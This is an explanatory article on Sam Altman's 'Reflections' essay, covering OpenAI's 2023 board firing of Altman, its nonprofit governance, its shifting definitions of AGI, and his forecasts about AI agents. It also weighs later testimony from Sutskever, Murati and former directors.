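# Sam Altman's "Reflections" (January 2025): the OpenAI Firing, the AGI Claim and the Forecast on AI Agents

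## The firing of November 2023 and the year before the essay

"Reflections" is a personal essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on his blog on 5 January 2025. It looks back on the two years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that started the current boom in artificial intelligence, in November 2022. Altman called his firing in November 2023 a failure of governance. He also wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does most work better than people do). He thought that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, might join the workforce in 2025. Judging his remark about governance requires knowing who fired him and how they were able to. The meaning of his claim about AGI depends on OpenAI's definition of the term, which has varied.

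### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Funders had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. But by OpenAI's account only about $130 million of the pledge ever arrived, as the Economist article *Non-profit motives* reported, and the most capable AI systems turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power.

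In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a remedy, a "capped-profit" company that could take outside investment. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors accepted all this in writing. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, an OpenAI investment vehicle, opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one.

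Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the board, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes. Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in the middle of the crisis. Altman had presented the arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that "the board can fire me, I think that's important."

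The nonprofit's bylaws, which California's charity regulator received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), let the directors fire Altman without warning. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman. But the directors were also the nonprofit's only "members", a separate legal role, and a majority of the members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, with no meeting or notice. Once a majority had removed Altman from the board, along with anyone likely to object, the remaining directors could dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written consent. It is an inference that the directors used exactly this route. OpenAI must also have changed the bylaws at some point, since the 2017 text allows at most seven directors and the company listed eight in March 2019.

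The board's size also mattered. Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. A majority now required four votes instead of five.

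### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, at about noon in California, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas and learned that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had removed him. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision within the hour. It said the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to keep his job, but he resigned the same day, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

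Over the weekend the company told its staff that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance", as Fortune (2023) reported. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and by Saturday the directors were discussing it. According to press reports at the time, they agreed in principle to resign but then let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, and Altman's return also depended on the directors clearing him of wrongdoing. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. They had also approached Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, about a deal that could have merged the two firms, but he declined.

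Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, which gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November they circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. About 745 of the 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the firing three days after voting for it.

By late Tuesday the two sides had a deal for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new three-person board with former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director remaining from the old board. Fortune (2023) described this board as more favourable to Altman, which seems right, though he and Brockman stayed off it for the time being and Altman accepted an investigation. Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms to staff on 29 November and added that Microsoft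 would have a non-voting observer on the board.

Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or to keep their jobs and shares, and the number of signatures doesn't show which. Toner, who was a party to the dispute, later said that employees had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back at once, that some stood to make a lot of money from a forthcoming share sale, and that some feared retaliation. The share sale was real. It valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing had put it at risk.

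### The review and Toner's reasons

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers had not caused the firing. It criticised the directors for acting hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. But it also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described the reasons for the firing, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate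 removal", and he rejoined the board.

That last phrase covers only whether Altman's conduct obliged the board to dismiss him. A board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and presumably most dismissals are of that kind. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the review to mean that the directors should not have fired Altman, which is more than the summary supports. Her observation that it left the loss of trust unexplained is better supported. OpenAI did not publish a full report. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board to have acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Another reason for caution is that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to go would have put them in a very awkward position.

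Toner supplied some of the missing detail on 28 May 2024, in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples were these:

- The board received no advance word of ChatGPT's release and learned of it on Twitter.
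- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund bearing the company's name, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more kindly than OpenAI's, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

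The quarrel over the paper came in late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman. According to Toner, a series of conversations with two executives that month persuaded them to do it. The executives described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and documents as evidence. The directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. This explains the secrecy that WilmerHale criticised, but not why the directors failed to prepare for what came next.

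The ChatGPT example got the headlines but is probably the weakest, since OpenAI's staff regarded the release as a low-key research preview and developers had had access to the underlying model for months. An undisclosed fund is a more ordinary and more serious matter for a board. Toner's complaint about safety processes is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause of the firing. She alleged that the directors could not find out whether OpenAI's precautions worked, because their main source of information was Altman and they had stopped believing him. She did not allege that OpenAI was about to release something dangerous.

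In a reply read out at the end of the programme, Taylor repeated the review's conclusions and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, but he did not address any of Toner's examples. Two days before the interview came out, Toner and McCauley (2024) had argued more broadly, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", so governments would have to regulate. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), OpenAI's new board agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected their account of events at the company.

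As of January 2025, the public had a summary that gave no details and one director's account, which gave details but no supporting documents. Sutskever's memo to the board and sworn testimony came out later.

Sutskever and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, the month of Toner's interview. Leike had jointly led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). It also emerged that month that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or later broke it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, that he had not known about the provision, and that he should have.

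### Three meanings of AGI

OpenAI usually defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition comes from its Charter, the statement of principles that the board was supposed to uphold. The standard is demanding. On a plain reading it covers physical as well as office work, and "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to steer it. It is also vague, because the Charter gives no test for AGI and no list of the work that counts.

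A second measure is a five-level scale that OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg. Level one is chatbots. Level two is "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level three is agents that can act for a user over several days, level four is "innovators" that help to make inventions, and level five is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Executives placed OpenAI at level one, close to level two. Unlike the Charter's definition, the scale lets OpenAI report progress without claiming to have reached AGI.

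The remaining definition is financial. For the purposes of their contract, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI means a product generating $100 billion in profits, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. A contract needed some definition because Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's access, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to make one early and Microsoft had every reason to want a high bar. (Since October 2025 an independent panel has had to verify any such declaration.)

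A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If several companies built systems that outperformed people at most work, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. A company could earn that much from very popular software that falls well short of the Charter's standard. Someone who says they know how to build AGI is therefore making a very large claim if they mean the Charter's definition, and a claim about future sales if they mean the one in the reported contract.

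### OpenAI in December 2024

OpenAI had some technical grounds for confidence at the end of 2024. In September it had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The full version followed in early December. On 20 December OpenAI announced a successor, o3, which at its most expensive setting scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. GPT-4o, the company's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. In terms of the five levels, these results were good evidence for "reasoners", but they did not yet show whether agents could work unsupervised for days.

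The company was also trying to replace the structure that had made the firing possible. In September 2024 Altman was reportedly planning to end the nonprofit board's control and take a large shareholding. That autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit. On 27 December it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, describes that nonprofit as entirely separate from the company, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

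Altman published "Reflections" nine days later, while the proposal was still pending. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal in that form. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement it reached in October 2025, under which the nonprofit still controls the company and can replace its directors at any time.

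## What the essay said and how observers responded in January 2025

Altman posted "Reflections" on the evening of Sunday 5 January 2025, US time. Bloomberg Businessweek published Josh Tyrangiel's long interview with him the same day. According to Mark Sullivan in Fast Company's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, OpenAI's press team had suggested an interview in which Altman would look back on the previous two years and "clarify a few things". Altman ended the essay by thanking Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting this". The essay is conciliatory and fairly vague. Altman was angrier and more specific in the interview, so the interview is a useful guide to what he meant.

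### ChatGPT and the firing

*Reflections* (Altman, 2025) starts with ChatGPT. Altman wrote that OpenAI was a quiet research lab in 2022, and that its staff had noticed developers enjoyed chatting with its model in a test area of the company's software. They built a demonstration of this, with the working title "Chat With GPT-3.5", and released it on 30 November. They had always expected AI to reach a tipping point and were surprised that the demonstration turned out to be it.

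Altman told Bloomberg a slightly different story. His colleagues thought ChatGPT wasn't ready and asked why he was making them launch it. According to *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time* (Keegan, 2025), he replied that they didn't appreciate what they had. This bears on Toner's complaint that the board learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman said he remembered that differently, but conceded that he had not told anyone to expect "a huge deal". If he saw more in ChatGPT than his staff did, he can't so easily excuse his silence by calling it a minor research preview.

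Altman wrote that the firing came as a surprise and that nobody could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wished he had done things differently, but did not say what. He also wrote that he had learned the value of a board with varied viewpoints and broad experience, and that good governance takes a lot of trust and credibility.

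Altman did not mention the WilmerHale review or the board's stated reason for firing him, which was that he had not been consistently candid with it. Someone who read only the essay would think the board had given no reason. The phrase "failure of governance" adds to this impression, because it describes a dispute about whether the chief executive told the truth as one about how boards should work. It could mean that the directors should never have fired him, that they had cause but handled it badly, or that the nonprofit structure itself failed. Altman included himself in the failure, but it's unclear what he was conceding.

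Altman was more definite in the interview. Futurism reported him saying that he had had issues with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts or problematic behaviour, and that they disliked "the way that I tried to get them off the board". Toner had alleged that he lied to other directors to get rid of her. His remark confirms that he tried to remove board members, and the plural suggests she was not the only one, but the remark doesn't confirm that he lied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the attempt was the main cause of the firing. In *OpenAI #10* he judged it likely that Altman had lied to board members about each other to engineer a majority. He considered the essay's account about as good as one could expect from Altman. He also thought that Altman knew much more about what had happened than he let on, and he strongly disagreed that OpenAI's governance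 was stronger afterwards.

Altman and Mowshowitz also disagree about the weekend after the firing. Altman told Bloomberg that the directors kept assuring him he was coming back and then announced Emmett Shear as chief executive, which he called "real deception". Mowshowitz replied that Altman and his allies had spent those days setting public deadlines and threatening OpenAI's collapse, and that the board appointed Shear as a temporary chief willing to help bring Altman back. Shear did help, and he stepped aside within days, which fits Mowshowitz's version. But the directors could still have misled Altman about when he would return, even if they always intended to reinstate him.

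Altman apparently meant "well-meaning" sincerely. He told Bloomberg that the old board had acted from "misplaced but genuine conviction" about the dangers of AGI, and that he respected that. In the same interview, Quartz reported, he complained in much coarser language about what its members had done to him and the company.

The longest passage in the essay is a footnote thanking Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Altman wrote that he was "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help" and that they stopped him from making several mistakes. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*, identified one of these. Altman's first instinct was to start a new AI company with Brockman, and the two men helped talk him out of it. Chesky, who was also a friend of Shear's, then helped broker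 the talks that led to Altman's return. Sullivan speculated that the pair may also have rallied employees and investors against the board, but Altman didn't write that.

### Departures and risk

Altman attributed the loss of senior staff to growth, writing that fast-growing start-ups have high turnover and that "interests naturally diverge". Sullivan found some truth in this, since OpenAI's research priorities changed sharply in 2024 with the move to reasoning models. Mowshowitz agreed that some departures were inevitable but said OpenAI had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers. Growth would explain departures across the company, but not a concentration among people working on safety, and Leike had publicly given a different reason for leaving. Altman also wrote that people attack a leading company for many reasons, especially when they compete with it, which applies to Elon Musk,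 who runs a rival firm, but not to Toner.

Altman defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems gradually so that developers and society learn from their use. The argument for it is that real use exposes faults developers did not foresee, and those faults do less harm while the systems are still weak. Mowshowitz guessed that the practice had been good for safety on balance so far, although it speeds up the race between companies and lets people get used to each step without noticing how much has changed. He objected to relying on it for superintelligence, because correcting faults as they appear works only if the faults of a far more capable system resemble those of present ones, and he did not believe they would.

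Altman named no specific risk from AI in the essay. The closest he came was a reference to "the need to act with great care". He was more specific in the interview, saying that he expected potentially serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology and that the long-term risks were hard to imagine precisely. He said the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". In 2015, as Time recalled, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the essay he announced that OpenAI would now aim for superintelligence, but he neither repeated his old view nor explained why he no longer held it. Of all the complaints about the essay, the complaint that Altman said too little about risk seems the most justified, though perhaps nobody should have expected a personal essay to include a safety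 plan.

### What "know how to build AGI" could mean

Altman wrote near the end of the essay that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and this sentence drew the most attention.

On the strongest reading of the claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, the company had a complete method and needed only to carry it out, much as a contractor builds a bridge from a finished design. A weaker reading is that the ideas were settled but OpenAI still had a lot of engineering to do and many chips to buy. The weakest is that the company had found a promising research direction, presumably reasoning models, and was confident it could solve the remaining problems. The difference matters for forecasting because money and time should be enough if only engineering is left, while a research direction can stall.

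Commentators tended to overstate Altman's claim. Kahn (2025), in *Why OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and AI skeptic Gary Marcus are both wrong*, wrote that Altman considered AGI "essentially a solved problem", which is Kahn's own interpretation. Sullivan thought Altman might be suggesting that OpenAI had already built AGI, but nothing in Altman's sentence supports that.

The second half of the sentence is just as vague. In *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, Al-Sibai asked what the traditional understanding could be, since OpenAI had defined AGI by economically valuable work and Altman had once called it a "magic intelligence in the sky". Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to any of OpenAI's five levels. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025) reported those remarks under a headline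 that itself used the term loosely, since the threshold was a score of 85% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

When pressed for a definition of AGI, Altman said that if you could hire an AI as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer, many people would call that "AGI-ish". This standard is much lower than the Charter's because it covers only one occupation. Five weeks later, in a post called *Three Observations*, he described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is also lower than the Charter's standard, because it requires AI to match people rather than outperform them.

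So the claim could be quite modest or enormous. It was believable in January 2025 that OpenAI had a good research direction towards an artificial software engineer, but no published result showed that it had a finished method for outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Altman said in the interview that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Time compared this with a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027. It also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who thought there was too much uncertainty to make any categorical declarations.

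### Marcus's technical objections

The most detailed technical reply came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longtime critic of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem. I don't*, he listed problems that researchers had known about for years, some for decades, and for which he saw no principled solution.

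Marcus mainly pointed to distribution shift, which means that a model does well on problems similar to its training examples but becomes unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He cited a test using problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. When researchers made small changes to the problems, such as renaming the variables, o1 did 30% worse. Renaming a variable doesn't change the mathematics, so the drop suggests that o1 was relying partly on problems it had seen before. Marcus suspected that reasoning models were strong mainly in fields where developers could generate large amounts of practice material, and he noted that OpenAI had offered no clean test of o3 outside those fields.

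He also listed unreliable common sense, the high cost of running the new models, diminishing returns from making language models bigger, and hallucinations, or invented facts. He blamed hallucinations on the lack of a separate, reliable store of records for the model to consult. Marcus argued that someone who really knew how to build AGI ought to have solved at least one of these problems, though he did not claim to be certain that AGI was far off.

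The objection from mathematics was already weakening. One Useful Thing's *Prophecies of the Flood* reported that o3, when it appeared, solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a private set written by mathematicians of which no earlier AI had solved more than 2%. But the mathematician in charge of the test said that only a tenth of o3's correct answers were to the set's research-level problems, and that most of those came from shortcuts instead of real understanding.

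Scores like these can't rule out Marcus's narrower suspicion about fields with plentiful practice material. Mathematics is the clearest example, and success there doesn't show how well the models do elsewhere.

Kahn thought Marcus was too pessimistic about AI in business but agreed that unreliability was a problem. Kahn wrote that many language models used without further safeguards were inaccurate 10% to 25% of the time, a rate too high for most business uses.

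### Agents at work

Altman's forecast about agents was more cautious than much of the coverage. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they may "materially change the output of companies". A column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, which NDTV ran as *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), dropped the "may" and said he had claimed that we would see such agents that year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025) made the same change in a subheading. Because Altman said only that this may happen and gave no probability, his forecast can't strictly fail, and critics could fairly say that he raised expectations but not that he promised anything.

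It is also unclear what would have fulfilled the forecast. A weak reading requires only that some agents do work that companies would otherwise have paid people to do, while a strong reading requires that agents measurably change companies' output.

Kahn described how far one large company had got with AI agents when Altman wrote. Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, had given its AI system, Toqan, to 25,000 employees. For harder questions, a model split the task into parts and assigned them to specialised agents, and another model checked the result and restarted the process if it found errors. Better models and guardrails had already cut Toqan's rate of invented answers from 10% to 2.5%. The agents reduced it to 1.5%, but each query used 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. At iFood, a Brazilian delivery company that Prosus owns, Toqan could handle 70%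 of the questions that staff would otherwise have sent to data analysts.

On the weak reading, agents had arguably joined the workforce before the essay appeared. Even Prosus was a long way from meeting the strong reading. Toqan saved each user about 48 minutes a day, around a tenth of an eight-hour day, but the savings came in short bursts, and the company found their value hard to measure. Users also needed about six months to learn how to get the most out of it. Kahn concluded that Marcus undervalued what businesses were already getting from AI and that Altman glossed over how much work it took to get it. The figures come from Prosus, which had every reason to praise the system, but they support Kahn's position well.

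Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic to the AI companies, though he was writing about their forecasts in general, not Altman's essay. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he acknowledged that insiders had money and status at stake in bold predictions but thought they sincerely believed them. He had also found Google's Deep Research agent useful. In a few minutes, it read 173 websites and wrote him a 17-page report with no obvious errors, although the report was somewhat shallow. Mollick doubted that organisations would change as quickly as the technology, which was a good reason to be sceptical of the strong reading for 2025.

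Olson focused more on how Altman made people believe his forecasts than on whether they were right. In the Bloomberg interview, he admitted that he had once picked 2025 as the date for AGI at random, and then offered a new date. Olson argued that admissions like this make the next prediction sound more credible and draw attention away from nearer problems, such as lost jobs and biased systems. She also worried that talk of imminent AGI would help politicians argue that the technology was moving too fast for ordinary regulation. Al-Sibai suspected a simpler motive, since the claim suited a company that needed ever more money for computing. These criticisms don't show that Altman was wrong, but they are a reason to give his confidence little weight as evidence, particularly as the random date was ten years away when he picked it and he now had far more at stake.

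### Superintelligence and the post of 20 January

Altman ended the essay by writing that OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim beyond" AGI, towards superintelligent tools that could massively accelerate scientific discovery and so increase prosperity. He expected that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see", but gave no date for superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, credited the essay with a prediction of superintelligence "in a few thousand days". That phrase is not in the essay; Altman had written it earlier, as Time noted.

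Altman added that, because of what was at stake, "OpenAI cannot be a normal company". Mowshowitz observed that Altman seemed to be trying to turn it into one, a fair point given the restructuring OpenAI had just proposed.

VentureBeat estimated that reactions on social media were about evenly split. They expressed feelings more than arguments. One enthusiast declared that AGI timelines were out and superintelligence timelines were in. A critic who had worked at JP Morgan in the days of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, thought he saw similar signs.

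OpenAI's staff added to the excitement. Two days before the essay, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher there, posted that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". In mid-January the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen speculated that OpenAI's reasoning models were producing training data for the models that would replace them, and that the company might be close to AI that improves itself. Rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret.

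On 20 January Altman tried to stop this. "Twitter hype is out of control again," he wrote on X. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and he asked his followers to cut their expectations "100x". The essay had reminded Marcus of Elizabeth Holmes, who was convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. Marcus now said that Altman had walked back his claims.

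Strictly speaking he hadn't, because a company can know how to build something it has not built. A post three days earlier by his colleague Noam Brown, a leading researcher on reasoning models, did more to narrow the claim. Brown wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", and that OpenAI was still early in scaling up its new approach. If he was right, OpenAI had a promising research direction in January 2025 but still had research to do as well as engineering.

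## What later evidence showed about the firing, 2025 to 2026

Three of Altman's claims about the firing can be checked against later evidence: that nobody could get satisfactory answers about why it happened, that it was a failure of governance by well-meaning people, and that OpenAI had since built a stronger system of governance. Much of this evidence comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Several of the people involved in the firing answered questions under oath from lawyers for both sides.

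### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified on 1 October 2025 that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the firing (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said he thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

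The directors had asked for the memo. Sutskever thought it was probably D'Angelo who asked him for screenshots, after they had discussed Altman's conduct. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The deposition supports only that he thought about it for that long, not that he conducted a year-long inquiry, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests.

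Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time. Sutskever's answers to Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed that he had checked very little of the memo. He had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to the people named in the memo. He said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to them because he "fully believed" Murati.

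In the most serious example, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He told Eddy that he had thought he knew at the time, and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

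Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever considered this lying, although two people can also understand a vague promise differently.

Sutskever also called the directors' process "rushed" and put this down to their inexperience in board matters, which supports Altman's description of a governance failure. His evidence complicates Toner's account of the quarrel over her paper. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to have published the paper, and he and Altman discussed her departure, which Sutskever at one point supported. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting her off the board, though this does not settle whether he lied to other directors to get his way.

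### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had spoken to more than 100 people, including Altman. They confirmed that Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of messages about Altman and Brockman, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes the article at length.

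The 70 pages are probably the 52-page memo about Altman combined with a similar one about Brockman, which Sutskever testified he also wrote and sent to the board. If so, the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it would be a mistake to count the 70 pages as a second, independent body of evidence against Altman.

Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in the documents. They described many smaller incidents, such as Altman apparently offering the same job to two people. They also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Amodei and Sutskever were never close, and both concluded that Altman himself was the problem. Their agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, although Amodei is now a competitor.

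Microsoft made an early version of ChatGPT available in India before it had passed the required safety review. Altman spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning this, and McCauley learned of it only when an employee took her aside after a meeting. This is a better example of what the board wasn't told than the launch of ChatGPT, because it involved a breach of a safety rule and a director could say exactly when and how she found out.

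The article also weakens Altman's claim that no one involved could get satisfactory answers about the firing. In a tense call afterward, the directors reportedly pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied that he couldn't change his personality. Altman told the reporters he didn't recall saying this. If the account is right, he had heard the directors' reason, at least in general terms, more than a year before he wrote the essay.

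Farrow and Marantz also reported that WilmerHale never wrote a report on its inquiry into the firing and gave only oral briefings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz concluded that the investigation was "mostly fake".

That criticism goes too far, given the scale of WilmerHale's inquiry. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, thanked the firm for an "extensive review" when OpenAI published the summary. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation. The stronger criticism is that without a written report, neither the public nor a future director can check how WilmerHale drew its conclusions from the evidence.

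Farrow also criticised the old board, telling WNYC that it had handled the firing badly and had not been very transparent. He thought the harshest descriptions of Altman were overdone, and that Altman was a people-pleaser who had begun to reckon with how this had hurt him. The reporters also spent months investigating damaging rumours about Altman's private life. They found no evidence for the rumours and found that rivals were spreading them.

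### The witnesses in Musk v. Altman

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Murati's evidence mattered most because so much of Sutskever's memo depended on her. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she testified by video that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Murati was describing what Altman had said to her, while Sutskever had only heard about it.

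She also said that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart.

Murati's testimony is the best support for Altman's claim that he and others could not get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. She was the interim chief executive and had supplied much of the evidence, but she also found the directors' explanation inadequate. The directors may have withheld examples partly because they would have identified her as a source, but that is speculation.

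Toner and McCauley had firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the board. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in her and that there was "no one single cause", according to Newsday (2026). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty, but the board had heard about that secondhand, from people inside the company.

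Shivon Zilis, another former director, backed up Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release without any communication with directors. She is hardly a neutral witness, though, as she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

These accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied on Murati, and Toner and McCauley relied partly on both of them. But Murati's evidence about what Altman told her is separate from the directors' evidence about what he told the board, and both support the same conclusion.

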